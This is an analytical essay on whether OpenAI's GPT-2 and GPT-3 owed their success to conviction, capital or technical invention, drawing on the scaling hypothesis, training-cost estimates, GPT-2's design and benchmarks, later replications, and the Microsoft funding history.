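# GPT-2 and GPT-3: were OpenAI's scaling bets won by conviction and capital or by technical invention?

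## The claim, the terms and where OpenAI's belief in scale came from

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that started as a nonprofit in 2015, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Both used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. OpenAI enlarged it and trained it on much more text. GPT-3 could then translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. OpenAI later built ChatGPT on GPT-3's successors.

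Many people credit OpenAI's success with GPT-2 and GPT-3 to conviction and money. The strongest version of this claim is that nothing essential was secret by 2019. The transformer had been published, the text was on the open web, and several companies had more computing power than OpenAI and could easily have spent the millions of dollars required. On this view, they held back because they did not believe that a bigger copy of a known network would be worth having. OpenAI's advantage was conviction, meaning the willingness to commit a large share of its resources to a hypothesis before knowing the result.

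The word "conviction" comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist. In an interview in early 2020, some months before GPT-3 appeared, he said that the ideas behind deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) "were all there". He said that data and computing power had been missing, and that once both had arrived, people still needed the conviction that combining them with existing methods would work. The essayist Gwern quoted the remark in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) and applied it to GPT-3, arguing that OpenAI's competitors had the hardware, budgets and people but lacked the conviction.

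Sutskever was answering a question about the previous ten years of deep learning, though, not about language models. That period began when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. The data he had in mind were examples labelled by people, which GPT models largely do without. He also said it had been reasonable to doubt neural networks, which had been the best method for almost nothing, until results on hard benchmarks settled the matter. On that account, the doubters changed their minds in good part because of evidence.

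Two years later Sutskever applied the thought to GPT-3 itself, telling the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022) that there had been three obstacles five years earlier: getting enough fast processors and making them work together on one network, having a network design that could turn that computing into good results, and realising that the attempt was a good idea. He called belief "a major, major part of the advance". But the network design was an invention, even if Google made it and gave it away. By Sutskever's reckoning, a laboratory with unlimited conviction in 2015 would still have got a much worse model for its money.

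The claim has to be broken into parts before anyone can test it, and three questions cover most of it. The first is whether the method was already published, because if OpenAI had to invent something essential, technique was scarce after all. The second is whether others could have paid, because if hardly anyone could, capital explains the outcome and belief adds little. The third is whether those who paid believed the hypothesis. A company may pay because it fears a competitor or wants to sell cloud computing, in which case its spending is not evidence of belief. The strong claim holds only if the answer to all three questions is yes, and the answers may differ for GPT-2, GPT-3 and the laboratories that copied them.

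Conviction in this sense does not require certainty. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project and now runs the rival company Anthropic, said in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that in 2019 he saw about a 50 percent chance that scaling would lead to very powerful AI. OpenAI still gave his project 50 to 60 percent of its computing power, according to a 2025 profile of Amodei in the newsletter Big Technology.

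### How a language model works

A neural network is a long calculation. It multiplies input numbers by its parameters, adds up the results, passes them through simple functions and repeats this over many layers to produce output numbers. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how each parameter contributed to the error on an example, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Engineers write the training program but not the rules that the finished network follows.

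To feed text into such a network, a program cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Loss measures how bad the model's predictions are, so lower is better. The loss on a token, in bits, is the number of times you halve 1 to reach the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave the token that came next a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gave one eighth, the loss is 3 bits. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead of base 2 and measure loss in nats, each about 1.44 bits. They average the loss over a large body of text.

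A slightly lower loss matters because it can reflect better predictions where the text depends on facts, logic or a character's motives. Gwern illustrates this with rough numbers, in bits per character. Blind guessing scores 8 bits, a model that has learned only how common each letter is scores about 5, and at about 2 bits a model's sentences begin to make sense. People guessing the next character score roughly 0.7. The remaining improvements are tiny on average because the hard cases are rare: a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" gains less than 0.02 bits over one that tosses a coin. In his conversation with Greenberg, Sutskever gives the example of the last page of a detective story, just before the culprit is named. To predict the name well, a system must have worked out a good deal of the plot.

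This is an argument that a perfect predictor would have to be capable. It does not show that a real network, with finite text and computing, would come close to being one. The scaling hypothesis adds the claim that ever larger networks of a suitable simple design, trained on enough data, do become generally capable. In 2019 that was a guess, and only a large and costly model could test it.

Pre-training is the long first round of next-token training. It needs no labels because the text itself supplies the right answers, so it can use almost anything people have written. For GPT-1, in 2018, OpenAI followed pre-training with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task. GPT-3 could often pick up a task without fine-tuning, from examples in the prompt, an ability known as few-shot learning.

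The transformer made pre-training on this scale practical. Before it, the usual network for text was the recurrent neural network, which reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Each step has to wait for the previous one, and information from far back tends to fade. For each token, a transformer works out how relevant every earlier token is and draws information from each in proportion. During training it can do this for all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run nearly all neural networks. Sutskever told Greenberg that recurrent networks had never made successful use of more than about a hundred words of context, compared with some 2,000 for GPT-3.

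People disagree about how much the transformer mattered. Gwern suspects that recurrent networks would have worked too, but at a much higher cost, and that the transformer mostly improved efficiency. Sutskever, who had done well-known work on recurrent networks, thought that one would not have benefited from the longer text, though he allowed that later advances might bring the design back. His view probably deserves more weight here. Even if Gwern is right, the transformer mattered because it made experiments cheaper, which changed who could afford to run them.

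That price depends mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations for a network with N parameters. Backpropagation takes about twice as many again, another 4N. Over D tokens of training text the total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or roughly 3.15 × 10²³ operations (FLOP). Researchers measure large totals in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day's output from a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-3's total is about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, close to the 3,640 that Gwern reports. A single machine of that speed would have needed ten years, so OpenAI ran thousands of processors side by side for weeks. OpenAI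 estimated that DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, had already used about half as much computing in 2017, 1,860 petaflop/s-days, to train its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero.

### Speech, a memo and a video game

OpenAI's belief in scale predated its work on language. Amodei, who had trained in physics and biology, joined the Chinese search company Baidu in November 2014 to build the best speech recognition system he could. Baidu had given his group a budget of $100 million, according to Big Technology. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023) that he began with the simplest experiments, which were adding layers to the network, training it for longer, and using more new data with less repetition. The results improved in very regular ways. He attributed the discovery to luck and to the job. A young academic has to come up with something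 clever and new, and gets little recognition for showing that an existing method works better when it is bigger.

Sutskever gave Greenberg a different reason why others missed it. He said people who work with a system every day feel its limits so keenly that they cannot imagine it without them. When Sutskever met Amodei, shortly before OpenAI started, he told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the pattern he had found in speech was general. He joined OpenAI in 2016 after ten months at Google, and he says he saw the same pattern there in games and robotics.

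He was not alone in seeing it. Baidu researchers published an early paper on scaling in 2017, as Gwern notes, so anyone who read the literature could have known about it. Amodei has said, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, that he and a group at OpenAI were among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. That may be fair for language models, but by his own account those dates are several years too late for the broader idea.

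Amodei set out his view in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates it to 2017, but he also told Patel that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would put it in 2018. He argued that clever new techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot. He recalls them as raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep absorbing more effort, and two points about keeping the numbers inside the network stable. Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, published much the same argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

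The memo's list only partly supports the case for spending that people cite it for. Amodei was arguing against the need for new ideas, but he was not claiming that money alone would be enough. A laboratory can buy compute and training time, but choosing broad, clean data, finding a good objective and keeping a huge calculation stable all take skill, and a mistake in any of them can waste the money.

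The most vivid evidence inside OpenAI came from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight over a map. The company trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning. The program played against copies of itself, and training strengthened the choices that led to better results. In 2017 it beat a top professional in front of an audience in Seattle. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court in May 2026 that the first bot trained on 16 processor cores, and that every week the team doubled the number of cores and the bot became twice as good. He said they kept "thinking this would peter out, but it never did" (reported live by Lopatto and Lawler, 2026).

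Brockman did not say what "twice as good" meant, and he was recalling events from nine years earlier on behalf of a company in which he held about $30 billion of shares. The growth in hardware is easier to check. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* (2026) reports that OpenAI Five, the later version that played as a full team, trained on 128,000 cores and 256 GPUs, and that Microsoft supplied some of the computing at a discount. The increase from 16 cores to 128,000 is about thirteen doublings.

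Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, remembered the project as a surprise. In an interview that Gwern quotes, he said that outsiders had given existing methods no chance at Dota and some people at OpenAI had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end, but the methods worked extremely well at the right scale. He added that a decent amount of the work was specific to the game. Such work can greatly reduce the training needed. When OpenAI retrained the system from scratch with the final version of its code, the new bot needed only 20 percent of the original training to beat the old one in 98 percent of games.

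Some of OpenAI's conviction came from its capital, so the two are hard to treat as separate causes. Amodei and Brockman came to believe in scale after they had used unusually large computers and watched results improve as they used more computing power. Researchers without that equipment could only read about the pattern, so it is hardly surprising that fewer of them were ready to bet on it.

OpenAI's leaders concluded almost at once that they needed more funding. Sutskever testified at the same trial, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that, for Sutskever, the Dota victory started the discussion about setting up a for-profit company. "To make progress in AI, you need a big computer," he told the jury, because the brain is a big computer, with a hundred billion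 neurons and a hundred trillion connections. When the judge asked what more computing had done for OpenAI, he compared it to the difference between an ant and a cat, and said that without funding there would be no big computer, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

This testimony suited OpenAI's defence, and Sutskever still owned a stake worth about $7 billion, though he had left the company. But Musk, on the other side of the case, agreed with him about the need for money. In a 2018 email that O'Brien quotes, Musk told his co-founders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He had come to think that competing with Google was futile, and he left the board that year. He was convinced that progress needed a big computer, but did not believe that OpenAI would get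 one.

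## GPT-2: a larger copy of an earlier model at a small price

GPT-2 appeared the year after Musk's email about needing billions, and training it cost about $43,000. That low price makes GPT-2 a good test of whether OpenAI's advantage was money. The GPT-2 paper also lists each technical change, which shows how much OpenAI had to invent. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model for fear of misuse and releasing only a much smaller one. It released larger versions in stages.

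### The sentiment neuron and GPT-1

The line of research behind GPT-2 began with *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the review so far was positive or negative, although its training data didn't label reviews as either. A cut-off on that unit's value classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3 percent accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised the figure only to 92.9 percent. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews whose sentiment mostly matched.

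This was an early sign that plain prediction could teach a network something people care about, and the training took only four graphics cards about a month. But the results were uneven. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy hardly improved after the first ten or so labelled examples, and the network finished slightly behind a simple classifier that counts short phrases. It also did badly at comparing sentences that described pictures and videos. Radford and colleagues put much of this down to the training text, which contained only product reviews and would have taught the network little about hospitality or atmosphere.

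Alec Radford then led the work on GPT-1, released in 2018, which used a transformer instead of a recurrent network and was trained on books instead of reviews. It had 117 million parameters and still needed fine-tuning for each task.

### What OpenAI changed

Wikipedia's article *GPT-2* quotes a description of the model as a "direct scale-up" of GPT-1, and the technical record bears this out. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, kept the GPT-1 design and made these changes:

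- **Size.** GPT-2 has 48 layers where GPT-1 had 12, and each layer works with lists of 1,600 numbers where GPT-1 used 768. That took the parameters from 117 million to 1,542 million, about 13 times as many.
- **Layer normalisation.** This step rescales the numbers passing through the network so that they do not drift towards very large or very small values. OpenAI moved it to the start of each sub-block, an arrangement already known from image recognition, and added one more after the last block.
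- **Initialisation.** Each layer adds its output to a running total. If the outputs start out random, the total grows with the square root of the number of layers that contribute to it. OpenAI therefore divided the starting weights of those layers by that square root, which keeps the total about the same size however deep the network is.
- **Vocabulary.** The list of tokens grew to 50,257. The program builds it from the 256 possible bytes by merging sequences that often occur together, so it can represent any text at all. OpenAI added a rule against merging letters with punctuation, because otherwise the list filled up with entries such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?".
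- **Context.** The network could look back over 1,024 tokens instead of 512.
- **Batch size.** The training program worked through 512 passages before each adjustment of the parameters, more than for GPT-1.

Apart from the increase in size, the changes are modest, and most draw on published work. The changes to normalisation and initialisation keep a deep network stable in training, which Amodei had listed in his memo among the things that matter. A competent team could have written them in an afternoon, provided it knew that a 48-layer network would need them.

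### WebText

Most researchers had trained language models on one kind of text, such as news articles, Wikipedia or novels. OpenAI wanted text as varied as possible, hoping it would include examples of many different tasks. The obvious source was Common Crawl, a free archive of the web many times larger than the datasets then in use. But Trinh and Le, who had used it in 2018 for work on common-sense reasoning, found many of its documents mostly unintelligible, and OpenAI ran into the same problem.

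Paying people to sift the archive would have been exceptionally expensive, so OpenAI relied on sifting that users of the discussion site Reddit had already done for free. It collected 45 million outbound links from the site that had each earned at least three "karma", a score based on upvotes. OpenAI extracted the text from the pages, removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest. It also removed Wikipedia, because many tests draw on it and training on the answers would inflate a model's scores. The resulting dataset, WebText, held slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. In their acknowledgements, Radford and colleagues thanked everyone who had written the text, shared the links and upvoted them.

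### Testing a model on tasks nobody taught it

In 2018, the usual way to build a language system was to collect labelled examples of one task, train on some of them and test on the others. Such a system estimates p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A system that performs many tasks must also take the task into account, so it has to estimate p(output | input, task). Some researchers had built the task into the network's structure. McCann and colleagues (2018) instead described the task in words and trained one model on ten tasks this way, but they still used labelled examples for each.

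OpenAI's idea was that the web is already full of tasks written out in words, along with their answers. WebText, for example, contains sentences that quote a French phrase and then give the English, and a network has to translate to predict the second half well. Radford and colleagues argued that training on labelled examples rewards a model for predicting the answer, while training on plain text rewards it for predicting everything, including the answer. A model that predicted the whole text perfectly would therefore also be perfect at the task. Like the detective-story argument, this holds only for a perfect predictor. In small preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than from labelled examples.

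It followed that the right test was to give the finished model a task with no further training, which researchers call zero-shot evaluation. To get a summary, OpenAI put "TL;DR:" after an article, because that is what people on the internet write before a summary. To get a translation, it showed the model a few pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and then an English sentence followed by an equals sign. (By the terminology that came in with GPT-3, this second test was few-shot.)

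Earlier language models had already done tasks they weren't trained for. Trinh and Le had used them to resolve ambiguous pronouns. Radford and colleagues said they drew more inspiration from a 2018 model that had learned to translate names between languages although its makers had trained it only to write Wikipedia articles. The GPT-2 work was new in making this ability the main test, across many tasks at once, and in choosing the training data with that test in mind.

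### Results at four sizes

OpenAI trained four models of the same design on the same text, so differences between them come mainly from size. Several of the tests measure perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 equals the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely words. In LAMBADA, one of the tests below, the model predicts the last word of a passage that people can complete only after reading at least 50 tokens of context.

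| Test | Earlier best | 117M | 345M | 762M | 1,542M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity (lower is better) | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy (%) | 59.23 | 45.99 | 55.48 | 60.12 | 63.24 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns (%) | 85.7 | 87.65 | 92.35 | 93.45 | 93.30 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |

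The largest model beat earlier records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was One Billion Word, whose sentences had been shuffled, which removed the long-range structure that GPT-2 was good at using.

Some of this gain came from the training text rather than from size. The smallest model, which is as big as GPT-1, beat the earlier records on three of the eight datasets, if LAMBADA is scored by perplexity. The 345-million model beat them on four and the 762-million model on six. Only the WikiText-103 record required the full 1.5 billion parameters. The text probably helped most on small datasets, where the earlier record-holders had only a million or two tokens to learn from. Radford and colleagues described the improvement with size as log-linear, meaning that each doubling brings the same gain. LAMBADA accuracy fits that only loosely,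 since a doubling added about six points among the small models and three among the large ones.

GPT-2's results were mixed on tasks less like plain prediction. The best known of these tasks is CoQA, a set of conversations in which one person asks questions about a document. GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs they had trained on. But a system built on BERT, a transformer that Google had published in 2018, was close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 also seemed to use simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document.

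GPT-2's summaries were poor. They averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases shared with a human summary. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the best specialised system scored 32.8. GPT-2 often confused details, such as how many cars had been in a crash. But its score fell to 15.0 when OpenAI left out the "TL;DR:", so the model had to some extent learned to summarise in response to that cue.

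GPT-2 scored 11.5 on French-to-English translation using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system that learned without paired texts scored 33.5. GPT-2 translated poorly, but OpenAI had tried to remove all foreign-language pages from WebText, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French there. GPT-2 answered 4.1 percent of factual questions correctly with no document to consult. The smallest model got no more than 1 percent right, and systems that could look things up got between 30 and 50 percent. Radford and colleagues judged the zero-shot results still far from usable in practice.

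So the evidence in February 2019 was more a trend than an achievement. Someone could reasonably conclude from the scores alone that GPT-2 was a curiosity, but the way the scores changed across the four model sizes might make them want to see a fifth.

### The training bill

The GPT-2 paper gives no training cost. The usual estimate relies on its authors' remark on Reddit that training took 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips (processors designed for neural networks) one week. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) calculated the cost from this in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. Thirty-two chips for 168 hours is 5,376 chip-hours, which comes to $12,902 at $2.40 an hour, their rate for capacity that Google could take back at any moment, or $43,008 at the full rate of $8. The commonly quoted $43,000 is therefore the top of a range based on list prices, and OpenAI may have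 paid less.

In *Ask HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, sharemywin asked what a copy of GPT-2 would cost. The first reply quoted a claim that OpenAI had used 256 TPUs, at $2,048 an hour, then gave the correction to 32. The $50,000 figure matches a different model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes a replication at Brown University in 2019 and puts the value of its cloud computing at about that amount.

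The cost of a model includes more than one training run. OpenAI also trained the three smaller versions and tuned the learning rate of each by hand, and some runs must have failed. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) suggests allowing for up to twenty runs, ten for each of two configurations, which would bring GPT-2 to about $860,000 at the full rate. A commenter in the Hacker News thread proposed multiplying by 10 or 100, and a hundredfold increase would give $4.3 million, not including salaries.

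A large technology company could have afforded even $4.3 million. Baidu had given Amodei's speech group $100 million in 2014. A closer comparison is a Google project from the same year as GPT-2, in which So and colleagues used an automated search to look for a better version of the transformer. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search cost up to about $147,000 on Google's own chips, more than three times the highest estimate for the GPT-2 run. It improved the best English-to-German translation score by 0.1 BLEU. Google was already spending this kind of money on language research, in this case to find a better network design.

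OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Google's chips, so the hardware was not exclusive to OpenAI. In the GPT-2 paper, OpenAI thanks several Google engineers for help with the training infrastructure, including Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer.

### Copies, in 2019 and since

The Brown replication is the best evidence that others could have made GPT-2 at the time. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling built it with computing donated by Google, before OpenAI had released its largest model. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another group, and hardly changed its settings. They rebuilt WebText from Reddit links, guessing at the filters OpenAI had not disclosed, and tried several times to reach OpenAI with questions but failed. Gokaslan and colleagues still reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets.

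Connor Leahy, who tried to replicate GPT-2 alone on chips donated by Google, had a harder time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he complained at length about Google's documentation and error messages. In his *Addendum* he admitted that his model differed from OpenAI's because he did not have all the details, and that he had let training and test data mix. His difficulties suggest that know-how mattered to some degree. Both projects also had the advantage of starting after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked.

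Matching GPT-2 has since become far cheaper. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reproduced the full-size model in 24 hours for $672 on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). His later project trains a more modern network, instead of a copy of GPT-2, until it beats GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes him in January 2026 as having done this in about three hours for $73, about 600 times less than the original cost. By March the time was down to 2.02 hours and the price to $48, or about $15 on spare cloud capacity, according to Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a project page he keeps up to date. The software company Apidog lists a faster run of 1.65 hours, or about $40 at the same hourly rate. That run used improvements that an AI agent had found by experimenting on small models.

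These later prices show that GPT-2's original cost is a poor guide to how difficult the problem was. They do not show that GPT-2 was affordable in 2019, and much of the drop came from invention. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits better chips, software, algorithms and data.

### What was scarce, if not money

GPT-2 was cheap enough to try without much capital or any certainty that it would work. A week on 32 chips was a small commitment for a laboratory that was training a Dota team on 128,000 processor cores in the same period. Conviction probably did help keep Radford and Sutskever on next-token prediction for two years, despite very uneven results in 2017.

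Data curation has a better claim to being a technical invention. WebText let a model no bigger than GPT-1 set records, and it solved a problem that others had been stuck on. It was a small but real technical contribution, and students could copy it from a few paragraphs of description.

The framing of the problem seems to me the strongest candidate for an invention in GPT-2, because Google already had the means to build a similar model. The largest BERT was about the size of the second-smallest GPT-2, so by late 2018 Google had the transformer, the chips and experience of training on large amounts of text. But Google, like nearly everyone, judged its model by how well it performed after fine-tuning. By that standard GPT-2 was a step backwards. BERT reads the text on both sides of a word, while GPT-2 sees only what came before, and Radford and colleagues doubted that more data and parameters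 would make up for this limitation. A team aiming for the top of the usual rankings had no good reason to build GPT-2, which looked promising only to people asking what it could do without fine-tuning.

This framing was itself a piece of research, and once OpenAI had published it, anyone could use it for free. It arguably also reflected belief in part, since only someone who half expected a text predictor to translate would think of testing it. All four models still underfit WebText, meaning that they had not yet learned all they could from it, and their scores on held-out text were still improving with more training. The next experiment was therefore easy to think of, and it would cost far more than $43,000.

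## Why Microsoft paid for OpenAI's computing in 2019

In July 2019, five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company and to build the supercomputer on which OpenAI would train GPT-3. Less than two years earlier, Microsoft had refused OpenAI a much smaller request for help, and several Microsoft executives had doubted that OpenAI was close to anything important. The deal supports the case for conviction if those executives had come to believe in scale, but if they had other reasons, OpenAI needed a rich partner with different motives to act on its own belief.

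Most of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, read more than 200 of the court documents and cautions that the latest batch is a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. The trial did not settle how to interpret the documents, because the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

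### Discounts from Amazon and Microsoft

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it listed Amazon's cloud business among its donors. Within hours, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote to his team to ask whether anyone had invited Microsoft. Amazon was selling OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. In August 2016, as that contract neared its end, Sam Altman, then OpenAI's co-chair with Elon Musk and later its chief executive, told Musk that he had negotiated a three-year, $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft.

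Emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* show that, under the donation, OpenAI would pay $10 million for $60 million of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI paid 24 cents an hour for a graphics processor instead of the list price of $1.15. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal, which implies that supplying the computing would cost it about $25 million. OpenAI used up its allowance about twice as fast as planned. In an internal slide deck, Microsoft justified the discount largely as marketing, since OpenAI would lend prestige to Azure's new graphics processors and attract developers and startups.

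In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. By June 2017 Sutskever was writing that 95 percent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that a large cluster had once been useful only for running many small experiments at the same time, which was why a university group could compete with Google. Many groups had since worked out how to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, so a laboratory with enough machines could run one 100 times bigger in about the same time.

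On this account, money became decisive because of a technical advance to which OpenAI was at most one of many contributors. Sutskever still thought in July 2017 that several key ideas were missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they had fast enough machines. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, at a cost of up to $18 million in the first year, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware could be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can match people across a very wide range of tasks.

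### The request that Microsoft refused

In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest graphics processors so OpenAI could train its Dota 2 bots. Altman followed up after the bots' one-on-one victory in August. He wanted to attempt the full five-on-five game. He thought this would take about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices, and he said OpenAI could fund only some of it.

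Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, was willing to go ahead if the company broke even or if the loss was small enough to count as marketing. His team calculated that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract, and he called it a "non-starter". Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology with Microsoft's Xbox games division in return for sponsorship. Xbox was interested, but not enough to cover the $35 million to $50 million of computing OpenAI was now asking for. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

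Microsoft's executives argued about OpenAI again in January 2018. Nadella had heard that Musk was telling everyone a big breakthrough was near. Nadella acknowledged that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams, but complained that Microsoft was just renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing from the work. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was highly sceptical that a breakthrough was near and wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of a breakthrough.

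Scott mainly worried that if Microsoft refused, OpenAI would move to Amazon and criticize Azure in public. Zander had a more serious worry, that OpenAI might then produce a major innovation and share it with a competitor. He thought Microsoft should refuse only if it was convinced that OpenAI would create nothing unique and valuable.

These emails are weak evidence that Microsoft did not believe in large language models, because nobody had proposed one. Shum described OpenAI as working on two main things, games and robots that learn by observation, and GPT-1 had not yet come out. Microsoft's refusal looks sensible, because the proposal was for a very expensive attempt to win at a video game, and OpenAI was a charity in which Microsoft could not own a stake.

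### Why donations could not pay for the plan

OpenAI announced $1 billion of commitments at its launch. Musk had proposed the figure because he thought the $100 million that Altman and Brockman planned to raise would sound "hopeless", and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk told the jury that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

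OpenAI's nonprofit raised roughly $135 million, about 3,000 times the usual estimate for the cost of GPT-2's training run but less than half the list price of the computing that Altman wanted for one project in 2017. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) noted that many corporate laboratories belonged to companies with large clouds of their own and did not have to pay market rates for servers. OpenAI also had to compete for staff, and Kahn reported that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. As a charity, it had no shares to offer employees, and Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that when OpenAI lost people, it was almost always over pay.

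The founders looked at several other ways to raise money. Talks with Musk about a for-profit company broke down in September 2017, after he had asked for a majority of the shares and initial control. He held back his donations during the dispute, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries. The founders also considered selling digital tokens to the public, but Musk decided this would badly damage OpenAI's credibility. He then suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, which by OpenAI's account would have brought an immediate budget of $1 billion, but the staff did not want to work there.

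In his January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman also wrote that he and Sutskever had persuaded reputable prospective backers that AGI could arrive within ten years. These people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. It seems that even people who believed in the goal were much more willing to pay for it if they might get a return.

In December 2018, ten months after Musk left the board, Altman sent him an update saying that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. After news about Dota and a robot hand, the update reported fast progress on language, two months before GPT-2 was announced. Altman also said that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Nine days later, Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI needed billions a year and had a zero percent chance of being relevant beside Google without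 a dramatic change. OpenAI was in no danger of closing, and it wanted the billions for experiments far beyond any it had run.

The founders may also have wanted to get rich. The judge's January 2026 order, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), quotes private notes from September 2017 in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. O'Brien reports that the importance of profit as a motive is still disputed.

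### OpenAI LP

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced its solution, a new limited partnership called OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business while limited partners put in money and share the profits. The original nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. OpenAI (2019) explained in *OpenAI LP* that it had decided to scale much faster than planned and would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers.

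The company capped each partner's profit. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board stayed in control. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The first investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and Hoffman's charitable foundation. All the employees and nearly all the intellectual property moved to the new company.

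The profit cap was very loose. According to the judge's order, it exceeded $250 billion in total, and the nonprofit would receive its share of the profits only after that. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and she doubted it was very constraining or very altruistic.

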